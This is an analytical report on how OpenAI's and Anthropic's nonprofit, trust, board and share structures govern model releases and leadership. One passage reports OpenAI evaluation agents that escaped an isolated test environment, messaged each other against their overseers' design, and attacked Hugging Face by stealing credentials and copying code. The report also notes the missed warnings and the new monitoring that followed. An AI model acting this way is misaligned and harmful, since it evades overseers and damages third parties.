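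The terms also partly make up for the public's inability to sue a PBC, because a public official can now go to court over OpenAI's governance without owning shares. Jennings's office represents the beneficiaries of Delaware nonprofits, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity. In California, the attorney general and the Foundation signed an agreement that neither can end alone, and a San Francisco court would hear any dispute about it.

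The attorney general has to be willing to act, though. The agreement's preamble emphasizes the jobs and tax revenue OpenAI brings to California, and its first term keeps the company's headquarters there. An attorney general might worry that threatening OpenAI in court would drive it away. The required notice gives Bonta's office 21 days to study a proposal, with experts whose reasonable fees the Foundation must pay, but no veto. To stop the proposal, the office would have to persuade the company or a judge. Senior PBC managers must also be available to meet the office every quarter, and members of a Foundation committee twice a year. Bracy and her co-author Orson Aguilar say they learned through a public records request that Bonta's office has confirmed it is investigating OpenAI.

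### How OpenAI decides to release a model

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the procedure for models that might cause severe harm, which it defines as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people or doing hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. It covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. A model with "High" capability in one of these areas needs adequate safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability also needs them during development.

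OpenAI's review of a model before release starts with automated tests. Staff send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders that decides whether the model has crossed a threshold. In early August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical capability in its model Astra. By 1 September, OpenAI had decided that Astra met the Critical threshold. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the model could, with the right tools and access, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

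Staff then describe the planned safeguards in a second report. The advisory group can recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards inadequate and suggest better ones, but it cannot block anything. The chief executive or someone he designates makes the final decision, and can accept the remaining risk, reject the group's advice, or decide without the group. He or his designate also appoints the group's members to one-year terms and chooses its chair.

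The Safety and Security Committee, made up of part-time Foundation directors, sits above the chief executive. Under the framework, the committee can review his decision and demand reports, and the board can reverse the decision. California's terms give the committee itself more power, allowing it to require extra safeguards or stop a release even if the model has passed every threshold in the framework. The Foundation and the PBC also had to sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the PBC's safety and security actions.

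Either the chief executive or the committee can stop a release, and the advisory group can delay one if the chief executive allows it. The wider Foundation board could also replace the PBC's directors, but the model might be on sale before the new directors met. The contract on the approval right isn't public, so it's hard to tell whether OpenAI needs the committee's consent for each release or can go ahead unless the committee intervenes. Kolter has mentioned a "final review" of models in testimony, so the committee probably reviews important models before release.

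The framework is out of date. OpenAI last updated it in April 2025, before the restructuring, so it mentions neither the PBC nor the committee's power to halt a release. It also contains no safeguards designed for Critical models. For cyber capability at that level, it required OpenAI to halt further development until the company had specified adequate standards. OpenAI expected to revise the framework before building such a model, but it did not promise a revision until 18 August 2026, when Astra was already close to the threshold. Two weeks later it rated Astra Critical without having published the revision. Not For Private Gain calls the safeguards for Astra improvised.

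OpenAI did slow down, however. In August, it said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it was strengthening its monitoring and security. It paused many of Astra's training and evaluation runs until they met a stricter security standard, and restarted its largest training run on 28 August. The new monitoring adds about 20 percent in computing overhead, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI was writing the standards for a model it had already built and wanted to sell, which is the pressure a framework written in advance should remove, although the pause arguably satisfied the rule about halting until standards existed. OpenAI has since released Astra models to the public.

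There is also some doubt about who prepares the evidence. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models, in July 2026. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. The committee has a right to information but few independent means of producing it, so it depends on the quality of the company's own tests.

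### Two formal delays and one missed warning

Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, testified in May 2026 that there had been "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said the committee's questions or requests for data had delayed a model on many other occasions. He also said that nobody had pushed back.

Kolter's sworn testimony is good evidence that the committee, which sits outside management, has used its power to delay models. It is weaker evidence about what would happen in a real conflict, because management seems to have accepted the committee's decision each time. OpenAI has not disclosed which models the committee delayed, for how long or why. The committee also existed before the restructuring, so the delays may predate the new terms.

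A harder test came in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that models under evaluation had escaped an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Not For Private Gain, drawing on OpenAI's technical report and press accounts, describes roughly 1,200 AI agents that found a way to exchange messages although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 of them took part in the attack, running code on Hugging Face's servers, stealing credentials and copying private code. OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were responsible, and did so only after Hugging Face had made the attack public.

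An early warning came in May, when OpenAI staff noticed agents communicating on an improvised message board but did not understand its significance. On 27 June the company's responders connected suspicious activity to the evaluation and advised that stopping it "was not required". After the agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, OpenAI patched it and resumed the tests three days later.

All of this happened before there was a release for the committee to approve. The committee has authority over both the development and the release of models, so it could have ordered the tests to stop, but only if it knew about them. OpenAI has not said whether anyone told the committee about the message board or the June warning. The company says the committee will oversee its investigation of the incident. In November, OpenAI said it now monitors all internal uses of its models that involve tools,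 according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

The episode suggests that a power to halt releases covers less of the danger than it used to. When OpenAI's models could only answer questions, they could do little harm before release. A model that can break out of a test environment can do harm while still in the laboratory, where engineers make safety decisions within hours and part-time directors hear about them later, if at all.

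### Two boards with nearly the same members

The Foundation is supposed to supervise the PBC, but in early September 2026 nine of its ten directors, all but Kolter, also sat on the PBC's board. The Foundation's directors are therefore mostly judging their own conduct when they assess whether the PBC's board has put the mission first. The nine were Altman, Taylor, Adam D'Angelo, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Paul Nakasone, Adebayo Ogunlesi, Nicole Seligman, David Vélez and Robin Vince.

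One advantage of overlap between the two boards is that directors who attend both sets of meetings know what the company is planning. OpenAI's directors complained in 2023 that they could not trust what Altman told them, and a completely separate Foundation board would hear even less about the business. The shared directors also have a legal duty to the mission when they act for the Foundation, and California's terms require them to take annual training on the difference between their two roles.

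A director who sits on both boards may have to weigh stockholders' returns in one meeting and ignore them in the next. Ellen Aprill, an emerita professor of tax law at Loyola Law School, told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, that for such directors "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Not For Private Gain also lists commercial ties to OpenAI or its market for six of the ten directors. Altman has investments in OpenAI's partners and suppliers. Taylor, D'Angelo, Vélez and Vince run companies that are customers, and Ogunlesi's investment firm is a partner in a $30 billion fund for AI data centres. A customer's chief executive might hesitate to delay a model that his own company is waiting for, though he isn't necessarily a pliant director.

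Kolter's position is meant to compensate for this. He attends every meeting of the PBC's board and its committees, and he receives all the information its directors do, including anything on safety and security. He has no vote there, and his power comes from the safety committee he chairs. Unlike the PBC's directors, he has no duty to consider investors.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who used to work at OpenAI, joined the Foundation's board in September 2026. He is also a non-voting observer on the PBC's board. The Foundation had one year to appoint a second director who was not on the PBC's board, and his appointment came about a month before that deadline. If nobody else has joined or left since, nine of the Foundation's eleven directors still sit on both boards, so the other two could raise concerns but would need at least four colleagues to win a simple majority.

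Two more people who have technical knowledge and don't sit on the PBC's board may matter more than their number suggests, provided they have staff to help them. But the Foundation made its first full-time hires only in March 2026 and still had no chief executive in September. Taylor testified in Musk's lawsuit that the PBC is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety", and described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about safety research, which the Foundation was never supposed to do itself, but that is still an odd description of a body whose most important task is to control the PBC.

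Outsiders cannot easily replace the Foundation's directors. Nonprofits have no owners, Columbia law professor David Schizer explained in testimony reported by Piedmont Exedra. The Foundation therefore has no stockholders to elect its directors. In 2023 the nonprofit's directors chose their own successors, and OpenAI has announced no change to this.

### Removing Altman and choosing his successor

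In 2023 a simple majority of the nonprofit's board could dismiss Altman. Since October 2025, removing the chief executive has required a vote of two-thirds of the PBC directors who are not employees, according to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026). Shopifreaks is an e-commerce newsletter summarising Schizer's analysis for Musk's side at trial, so it may leave out important details of the bylaws' wording.

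If that account is right, and the PBC's board is the same as in September, six of its eight non-employee directors would have to vote against Altman to remove him, so any three could block his removal. This rule alone would not have saved him in 2023, when all three non-employee directors wanted him out. The larger board is more of an obstacle than the higher threshold, because six people would have to agree, probably in secret, whereas four were enough in 2023.

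The Foundation could also use its Class N stock to replace PBC directors who refused to dismiss him, though most of the people making that decision would be those same directors.

The attorneys general's terms do not specify how OpenAI would choose Altman's successor, though the PBC's board would normally make the appointment. California required that board to set up a nominating and governance committee of independent directors, but in September Not For Private Gain found no public confirmation of the committee's existence or membership. The failed interim appointments of 2023 suggest that a board cannot credibly threaten to dismiss a CEO unless it has a replacement in mind. The choice also matters for safety because the successor will inherit the final say on releases under the Preparedness Framework.

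Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's nonprofit mission challenged its conversion to a for-profit company. Weeks before the trial, he said he would also ask the court to remove Altman as chief executive. OpenAI objected that this last-minute change raised many new issues (Perlman, 2026, *OpenAI Says Musk Remedy Shift Leaves 'No Case Left To Try'*). Its broader defence was that Musk wanted to damage a leading competitor of his own AI company (Bloomberg Government, *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*).

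Schizer testified that a nonprofit's board has a particular duty to select and evaluate the chief executive, and may properly dismiss one who isn't advancing the mission. He also said that if the facts were as Musk's lawyers claimed, OpenAI had departed from customary nonprofit practice in several ways. The verdict for OpenAI left both Altman and the 2025 structure in place, though Musk plans to appeal.

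### The planned listing and control without a stake

In August 2026, two months after OpenAI's confidential filing, Friar told employees that the company would be public in 2027 or sooner. It was still private at the end of November.

Going public would test the Foundation's control, because public investors may want more say than OpenAI's present owners have. Stock exchanges let a company skip some board independence rules if one holder has over half the votes for directors, as the Foundation probably would. The California agreement would still require a majority of independent directors. Nothing in that agreement ends the Foundation's powers if OpenAI goes public, but Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that those powers and the safety committee's contractual rights will remain.

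The Foundation's wealth depends on how investors will price OpenAI's shares. Its 26 percent stake was worth about $130 billion in October 2025. In March 2026 OpenAI finished raising $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion. If all of that money bought new shares, the Foundation's stake shrank to about 22 percent, worth roughly $190 billion. One reported figure for its total assets is $167 billion. At November's valuation of $1.25 trillion, a 22 percent stake would be worth about $275 billion. By comparison, the Foundation planned in March to spend at least $1 billion over the following year.

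Bracy and Aguilar object that the Foundation could sell all its ordinary shares and still choose the board, because control comes with its Class N stock. Other investors would then depend on a body that must put the mission before the share price and would lose nothing if the price fell. Their coalition has asked the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates share sales, to pause the listing or attach conditions until OpenAI fully discloses such risks. Bracy and Aguilar also point out that the PBC's charter doesn't define the "safety and security" decisions in which investors' interests don't count.

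The Foundation's veto does not depend on how many shares it owns, which is mostly an advantage for the mission. The Foundation can sell shares to pay for grants without giving up the veto, and the fewer it owns, the less money it loses by delaying a profitable model. The danger for the public is that the Foundation could keep control but stop using it, since neither a financial loss nor an election would prompt its directors to pay attention.

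Aprill thinks the final terms protect the mission better than earlier proposals that would have left the nonprofit mainly handing out grants. She is right, and Kolter's committee is the clearest improvement. But the terms protect the mission less well than the structure OpenAI had before 2025, when the mission came first in every decision, not only in those about safety. Aprill also warns that it is "really hard to know how well a company is governed" when it has to publish so little.

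OpenAI told critics in 2025 that it obeyed the law and that the restructured nonprofit would have far more to spend on the public's behalf. It wrote to Bonta before the terms were final and before Bracy raised the question of a Foundation without shares. The agreement it signed that October only partly addresses her question. The Foundation must notify California before it consents to a change of control, but the agreement does not require it to keep a minimum stake in the company it governs.

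## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

OpenAI's Foundation descends from the nonprofit that started the company. Anthropic was a for-profit business from the beginning, so its founders had to design an outside check themselves.

When Anthropic described its new Long-Term Benefit Trust in September 2023, it explained why it did not think the public benefit corporation (PBC) form was enough. A PBC's directors are free to weigh the public's interests, but they answer only to stockholders and often receive part of their pay in shares, so they have little incentive to use that freedom.

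Anthropic's argument relied on externalities, which are costs or benefits that fall on people who took no part in a transaction. People living downwind of a factory, unlike its customers, have no contract they can refuse. Anthropic expected AI to have unusually large externalities, including national security risks and threats to humanity as a whole, and thought the law had not caught up. It had in mind extreme cases, such as a choice between testing a model carefully for catastrophic risks and being first to market. It did not want the trust to interfere in everyday business, where it saw little conflict between profit and the public good.

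### The design

Anthropic wrote an early version of the trust, the Long-Term Benefit Committee, into its first large investment agreement in 2021. The committee was not due to elect a director until 2023, and Anthropic revised the plan in the meantime. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, describes the revised design. All three were Anthropic's outside lawyers on the project, so they explain the design well but are unlikely to criticize it harshly.

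Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a purpose trust, which Delaware law allows to exist for a goal rather than for beneficiaries. Most trusts hold property for beneficiaries, who can sue a trustee who neglects them. The Trust's purpose matches the company's, and the trustees must use their powers to make sure that Anthropic strikes the balance required of a public benefit corporation. They therefore have to give profit some weight. OpenAI's directors had a stronger mandate in 2023, when their primary duty was to humanity.

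The trust's power comes from its Class T stock. According to *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026), this stock has been a single share since September 2026, with no claim on profits and no expiry date. The share lets the trust elect and remove most of the directors, but not the chief executive.

When Anthropic announced a new trustee in 2026, it wrote that trustees own no shares in the company, receive none of its profits, and are paid only for their time. They would lose only their fees if Anthropic collapsed, whereas OpenAI's employees stood to lose a great deal of money if their company collapsed in 2023.

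Trustees serve one-year terms, with no limit on renewals, and elect new trustees by majority vote. Morley and colleagues compare this arrangement to the board of a nonprofit hospital, and say the short terms make trustees re-evaluate one another often. The short terms also allow a majority to drop a dissenting colleague within a year.

### Who the trustees are

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. It said it was looking for thoughtfulness, strong character and a deep understanding of AI's risks and benefits. Kevin Frazier, who directs the AI Innovation and Law Program at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that the arrangement is "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He thought the founders' role in choosing them might help preserve the mission but also raise questions about the trustees' independence.

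Founders who care about the mission will look for trustees who share it, and those trustees will probably also share the founders' view of what it requires. Anthropic holds that it can do good safety research only if it builds frontier models and succeeds commercially. Trustees who accept that premise may press the company to be careful, but they are less likely to ask whether it should build frontier models at all.

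| Trustee | Background | Position in November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neil Buddy Shah | Global health; heads the Clinton Health Access Initiative | Original trustee, still chair |
| Jason Matheny | Policy research; headed the RAND Corporation | Original trustee, left December 2023 |
| Paul Christiano | AI safety; founded the Alignment Research Center | Original trustee, left April 2024 |
| Kanika Bahl | International development; headed Evidence Action | Original trustee, gone by summer 2026 |
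| Zach Robinson | Nonprofit management; interim head of Effective Ventures US | Original trustee, gone by summer 2026 |
| Richard Fontaine | National security; heads the Center for a New American Security | Serving |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | Law and international affairs; former California Supreme Court justice | Joined January 2026, left in August |
| Ben Bernanke | Economics; former chair of the Federal Reserve | Serving since summer 2026 |
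| Christopher Stubbs | Physics; Harvard professor and government science adviser | Serving since October 2026 |

Shah is the only remaining trustee from the group the company selected, so the company's initial selection matters less than it did. But the company still has a say in each new appointment. The 2023 terms required trustees to consult the directors and the chief executive about appointments and consider their views. Zinner (2026), who read the final prospectus, reports in *Anthropic After the IPO* that trustees must now give advance notice to the board's nominating and governance committee.

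Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, sits on that committee. She can do so because Anthropic is a controlled company, which exempts it from some independence rules. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, traces that status to the trust's power over the board. The trust is meant to check Anthropic's leaders, but a side effect of its power is that one of them can sit on the committee that hears about new trustees in advance. She can object to a candidate, but the trustees decide.

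Cuéllar's departure raises a different doubt, because a rule against owning shares does not stop a trustee from hoping for a senior job at the company. He left after about seven months to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). Nothing public suggests that hopes of a job affected his judgement as a trustee, but a waiting period between the two roles would remove the doubt.

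The trust has also lost its specialist in AI safety. Christiano, the only alignment researcher among the first five trustees, now sits on the board of OpenAI's Foundation. None of the four current trustees has made a career in the field, though Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) still describes the trustees as experts in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the trust "continues to look like a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

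Anthropic presents the trustees' range of backgrounds as a strength, because advanced AI will affect economies, international security and democratic institutions as well as technology. Bernanke ran a central bank through a financial crisis, which is relevant experience for trustees who expect to matter mostly in emergencies. But if they had to decide whether a model's safety tests were good enough, they would depend heavily on other people's explanations.

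### Seats gained and seats filled

The trust's power to elect Anthropic's directors grew in stages, from one of five to two and then three, as time passed or as Anthropic reached fundraising targets. The company promised that the trust would elect a majority within four years in any case. Anthropic said the delay would let it correct an experimental structure, and that young companies often work best with few people involved in each decision. It expected checks to become more important as the company's effects on society grew.

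Zinner reports that the trust has had the right to elect four of seven directors since February 2026, well before that deadline. It has been slower to fill those seats. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), by a pseudonymous writer called loops, lists the directors as of 7 October.

| Date | Directors the trust could elect | Seats filled or empty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | One of five, rising to three by 2027 at the latest | No appointment announced that year |
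| About May 2024 | Between one and three of five | Jay Kreps joins |
| February 2026 | Four of seven | Kreps still serving |
| May 2026 | Four of seven | Kreps resigns |
| October 2026 | Four of seven | Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan; one seat empty |

Kreps, a technology executive, stepped down after two years. The writer supposes that he had a conflict of interest. Hastings co-founded Netflix, Liddell served in the Trump White House, and Narasimhan runs the drug company Novartis. When Anthropic announced Liddell's arrival, it did not say who had appointed him, and loops worked out by elimination that the trust had. KSL's report on the board three weeks later mentions the same three outside directors and no successor to Kreps.

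A single vacancy left the trust's directors without a majority. Three directors held their seats through the trust, and the other three were Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Yasmin Razavi, whom the preferred stockholders had elected. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive broke ties if he was a director and had no conflict of interest in the matter. If the board had split along those lines on an ordinary question, Dario Amodei would have decided it. He would have had a conflict on a motion to dismiss him, but the trust's three directors would still have needed one more vote to pass it. The vacancy therefore made it harder to dismiss the chief executive, whereas vacancies on OpenAI's board had made it possible to dismiss its chief executive in 2023.

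Directors do not always vote with the people who elected them, so the vacancy may have had little effect on any decision. But it came at a poor time for the trust. The seat for its fourth director was empty for at least five months, during which Anthropic filed confidentially to go public, amended its charter and settled on a share structure that gives its founders a majority of the ordinary vote.

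The trust itself was short of trustees. In early 2024 it had not replaced either Matheny or Christiano. Bernanke's appointment in 2026 brought it to four members, Cuéllar's departure reduced it to three, and Stubbs's appointment brought it back to four. One of its five positions was still vacant when Anthropic filed its final prospectus in November. Good candidates may be scarce, since many people with suitable experience work for Anthropic's customers, suppliers, investors or rivals. Still, three or four part-time trustees have to look for new directors and new trustees at the same time, and each search can delay the other.

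The charter adopted for the listing also requires an additional approval for one of the trust's four seats. The trust can therefore fill only three of the seven board seats on its own, the same number that the founders control through their Class F share, and it needs the additional approval to choose a majority.

### Notice, advice and consent

Anthropic must notify the trust before it takes actions that could significantly change the company or its business, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of the company's shares. Notice gives trustees time to ask their directors to vote against a plan, or to replace directors who would support it, but it does not let trustees stop the plan themselves.

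Trustees also advise the board and management on major decisions, especially about AI's risks and effects on society, but managers don't have to follow the advice. A separate agreement lets trustees request any information or resources reasonably suited to the trust's purpose. Anthropic can refuse in some cases, for example to protect confidential customer information or to avoid effort clearly out of proportion to the benefit. Trustees have far more access than an ordinary stockholder, but they still need to know what to ask for. OpenAI's missed warnings before the Hugging Face attack show how easily an important fact can never get beyond the engineers who noticed it.

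The trust can block most decisions only through the directors it elects. Some accounts make it sound stronger. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* article, describes it as having authority to block important decisions.

One important exception is in Anthropic's procedure for releasing models, which Sharma (2026) describes in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*. Before each release, a group of employees called the Frontier Red Team examines whether the model could help someone carry out cyberattacks. Anthropic then decides case by case whether to delay the model, restrict who can use it, or withhold it from general use. The board's safety and risk committee, made up of Narasimhan and Liddell, helps oversee this work.

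Under the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's counterpart to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company writes a Risk Report, which assesses the dangers and supports a plan for developing or deploying its models. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether the assessment and the plan are adequate. Ordinarily, neither the board nor the trust has to agree.

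Both must explicitly approve the report if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic adds relatively little risk because other companies' AI systems already pose it. Requiring outside consent here is sensible because a company in a race can nearly always point to a competitor that is about to release something similar. If every company reasons this way, all of them can justify releases that none would make alone. The trustees do have a veto in this case, since the report can't be approved without them.

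The veto has limits, though. Somebody has to decide whether a report relies "heavily" on that argument, and managers who wanted to avoid a vote could give more weight to their own safeguards. Sharma asks who ensures the company gets the approvals before it proceeds, and how it would settle a disagreement among management, the board and the trust. The rule is also part of a company policy, which is generally easier to change than a charter. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen anything in Anthropic's prospectus that explicitly requires decisions about dangerous models to go to the board.

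The trust's veto is narrower than the power of OpenAI's safety committee, which can halt a release regardless of the company's argument for it. But the trustees do not sit on Anthropic's board, while most of the OpenAI Foundation's directors also sit on OpenAI's board.

Sharma also proposes testing whether a company could afford to use its power to delay. He suggests that boards ask their finance chief to work out the effects of a 90-day pause before they approve a launch. Anthropic has about $70.7 billion of contractual commitments due in the twelve months after 30 September 2026, according to Zinner, but it also expected to keep about $117 billion from its stock offering and the private sale alongside it. It could probably pay its bills during a 90-day pause, though investors' reaction to the lost revenue might be a bigger problem.

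### The failsafe

In 2023 Anthropic had to make the trust hard to undo without making its mistakes permanent. Morley and colleagues describe three ways to make important changes to it. In two of these, the trustees agree on a change with either the stockholders or the directors. They could use the route through the directors only until the trust gained the right to elect a majority of the board. This limit makes sense, because after that point the trustees would be negotiating with a board they had mostly chosen.

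The third route was the failsafe, which let a large enough majority of stockholders change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic justified this by calling the trust an experiment that it was "not yet ready" to recommend to others. The lawyers added that the provision protected stockholders against the trustees' actions. The required majority would rise as the trust gained power, because there would be more experience to rely on and more at stake.

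Anthropic did not publish the share of voting power needed to override the trust. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, collected the little public information and drew attention to the override. Without knowing the threshold, outsiders could not tell whether the trust was secure. If a few large investors could reach it together, they could abolish the trust the first time it cost them money, and trustees who knew this might avoid any decision that would. Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* gives the threshold before November 2025 as 75 percent of the voting power, but the wiki's own check rated this claim only partly correct because the figure applied under certain conditions.

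Under the structure Anthropic adopted for its listing, the trust can still be overruled, though by different people than before. Mowshowitz concludes from the registration statement that the founders and employees can overrule it together. This is consistent with Stokel-Walker's report that changes to the structure need substantial agreement from several parties. The charter in force before the listing offered no easier way to bypass the trust, since converting the Class T stock into ordinary shares required the trust's consent as well as large majorities of other stockholders.

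Critics had worried most about Amazon and Google. After the listing, Amazon owned 14.6 percent of Anthropic's stock and Google owned 13.4 percent, but both held Class N shares, which have no vote on ordinary matters. People inside the company now seem to pose a greater threat to the trust than outside investors do.

That protects the trust against a financial takeover but makes it a weaker check on the founders who lead Anthropic. The founders cannot override the trust alone, so its power to check them depends on whether employees would ever side with the trustees against them. In 2023, OpenAI's staff sided with their chief executive against the board, and had to threaten to resign because they had no formal vote. Anthropic's employees can vote on some matters, so the founders could seek their support through a legal procedure without putting the company at risk.

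Anthropic's filing also allows for the possibility that the trust loses its Class T share to someone not bound by the mission. The directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions, but this is modest protection because such provisions bind any PBC's board only weakly.

The trust could become more powerful over time. Its share has no expiry date, whereas the founders' Class F share disappears after 90 days in which fewer than three of the seven founders remain in the company that holds it. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic after that. The trustees choose their own successors, so the people serving now will influence who holds that power. This is one reason Fried and Reiter's warning about mission guardians applies to Anthropic as well as OpenAI.

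### Publishing the trust agreement

Until October 2026 outsiders had to judge the trust mainly from Anthropic's announcements, its lawyers' summary and its charter. On 7 October loops asked Anthropic to publish the trust agreement, arguing that the public has an interest in knowing who governs increasingly capable AI. In the same post, loops called for the release of a separate voting agreement, which might restrict the trust's choice of directors. Two weeks later the *Wall Street Journal* article carried by Bilanz complained that a trust with enormous influence over the company operated under undisclosed rules.

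Anthropic made the trust agreement public on 26 October by filing it as an exhibit to its registration statement. The company had kept the agreement private for three years and released it as part of a stock market listing, so it is hard to credit the disclosure to the critics or to the trust. Anthropic has also published its *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), which ends with a commentary from the trust. In the foreword, Daniela Amodei writes that the company has made significant progress on its mission, "but I wouldn't expect anyone to take that on faith". Anthropic plans to repeat the report every year, although Delaware law does not require it to.

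The published agreement specifies how many shares stockholders need to enforce the trust's terms in court, which the lawyers' account had left unclear. Sharma reports that an investor or group must own at least 10 percent of the relevant voting shares, have held them continuously for a year, and keep them until the case ends. The calculation excludes the founders' Class F share and any shares that trustees own. The trustees, the company and the holder of the Class F share can each enforce the agreement without meeting this test.

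Few outside investors could meet the 10 percent threshold. Amazon, Google and Anthropic's own Public Benefit Fund hold about a third of the company's stock in shares without ordinary votes. If the threshold applies to the remaining two-thirds, meeting it would have taken roughly $100 billion of stock at the November valuation. That is about 50,000 times the $2 million stake needed to sue Anthropic's directors under the PBC statute. Someone who first bought shares at the listing could not bring such a case before November 2027, however many they bought.

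## Anthropic's founders keep the majority vote at its 2026 listing

Until November 2026, Anthropic's founders had only the votes that came with their shares, and their stakes were small. Dario Amodei owned about 2 percent of the company, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*. The charter Anthropic adopted for its stock market listing guarantees him and six colleagues a majority on most stockholder votes. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that extra votes were new for Anthropic's leaders and were meant to help insulate them from outside shareholders.

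### The listing

Anthropic priced its initial public offering (IPO) at $83 a share on 18 November (Anthropic, 2026). Krudy (2026) reported in *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut* that the company had expected $70 to $78 and had raised the number of shares on offer from 825 million to 980 million. The banks running the sale then used an option to buy another 147 million shares. Trading began on Nasdaq on 19 November, and the shares closed at $97.17 that day and $88.91 the next.

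Seven technology companies, most of them Anthropic's suppliers, also paid $26 billion for shares without ordinary votes. Anthropic said the public and private sales totaled $119.5 billion before fees. About $2 billion of that went to existing stockholders who sold some of their shares.

Most press reports valued the company at $1.5 trillion. Souissi (2026) explains in *L'IPO d'Anthropic, argent et pouvoir* that this figure includes shares Anthropic may have to issue later, for example to employees with stock options. Counting only the 13.2 billion shares that existed after the two sales gives about $1.1 trillion.

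### Five classes of stock

Anthropic has five classes of stock, and three of them pay their holders nothing.

| Class | Who holds it | What the holders vote on | Share of profits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Public investors, founders and other stockholders | General stockholder matters, with one vote per share and 49.9 percent of the total | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google, and Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | Only what the law requires | Same as Class A |
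| F (one share) | A company owned by seven co-founders | General stockholder matters, with 50.1 percent of the total | None |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Electing and removing most of the directors | None |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | "Certain limited matters" | None |

General matters include the election of the three directors whom the trust does not choose.

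According to its filings, Anthropic planned in October to authorise Class E, the employees' class, when the offering closed. By 17 November, it had moved the authorisation to immediately before the closing, so the class would exist before public investors owned any shares.

Souissi calculates that about 43 percent of the stock is Class N, which has no ordinary vote. A Class N share generally becomes a Class A share, which does, when its holder sells it to an unaffiliated buyer. For example, a pension fund that bought Google's shares could vote them, even though Google can't.

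Large partners have other ways to influence Anthropic. Google bought $20 billion of its stock in 2026, and Anthropic has agreed to pay Google at least $121 billion for cloud computing by July 2033. Broadcom bought only $1 billion, but Anthropic owes it about $161 billion under their contracts. Zinner notes that suppliers' contracts determine when Anthropic can draw on promised financing and what happens if it doesn't pay its rent. He adds that this doesn't show any supplier has used those rights to pressure the company.

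Microsoft had this kind of informal power over OpenAI in 2023. Anthropic has several large suppliers, so it probably depends less on any one of them, but replacing Google or Broadcom quickly would still be hard. Taking away a partner's votes does not reduce its commercial power.

### How one share always has 50.1 percent of the vote

The Class F share has no fixed number of votes. It has as many as it needs to make up 50.1 percent of the total. If Class A holders have *A* votes and the founders' company has *F*, then

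*F* / (*F* + *A*) = 0.501, so *F* = (0.501 / 0.499) × *A*, or about 1.004 × *A*.

Souissi's share counts, adjusted for the banks' option, imply about 7.73 billion Class A shares after the listing. The single Class F share therefore had about 7.76 billion votes, about 31 million more than all Class A shares combined. The table shows what would happen if the number of Class A shares rose.

| Situation | Class A votes | Class F votes | Class F's part of the total |
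| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| After the listing | 7.73bn | 7.76bn | 50.1% |
| Anthropic sells another 1bn Class A shares | 8.73bn | 8.77bn | 50.1% |
| Partners sell all their Class N shares, which become Class A | 13.37bn | 13.42bn | 50.1% |

Anthropic's founders keep their full majority no matter how much the company raises from the public, and they don't lose influence when they sell their own shares. Founders of other companies often hold shares with ten votes each. They lose some influence when the company sells new stock, and more when they sell their own.

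The founders also own ordinary Class A shares, about 240 million each according to Lichtenberg. Together, the seven founders hold roughly 1.68 billion of these shares, or about 22 percent of Class A. Those shares alone would have given them 22 percent of the vote after the listing, so they would have needed other investors' support to win. Class F raises their share of the vote to about 61 percent if they all vote the same way.

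Each founder has pledged to give away 80 percent of their Anthropic equity. At the listing price, a founder's 240 million shares were worth about $20 billion, so keeping the pledge would leave about $4 billion. The seven founders would then own 336 million Class A shares in total, and their combined vote would fall from 61 to about 52 percent, which is still the majority they need to keep control.

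Lichtenberg reports that a founder could give away up to 98 percent of their shares and still help decide how to use the Class F share. The founder would then own about 4.8 million shares, worth around $400 million at the listing price.

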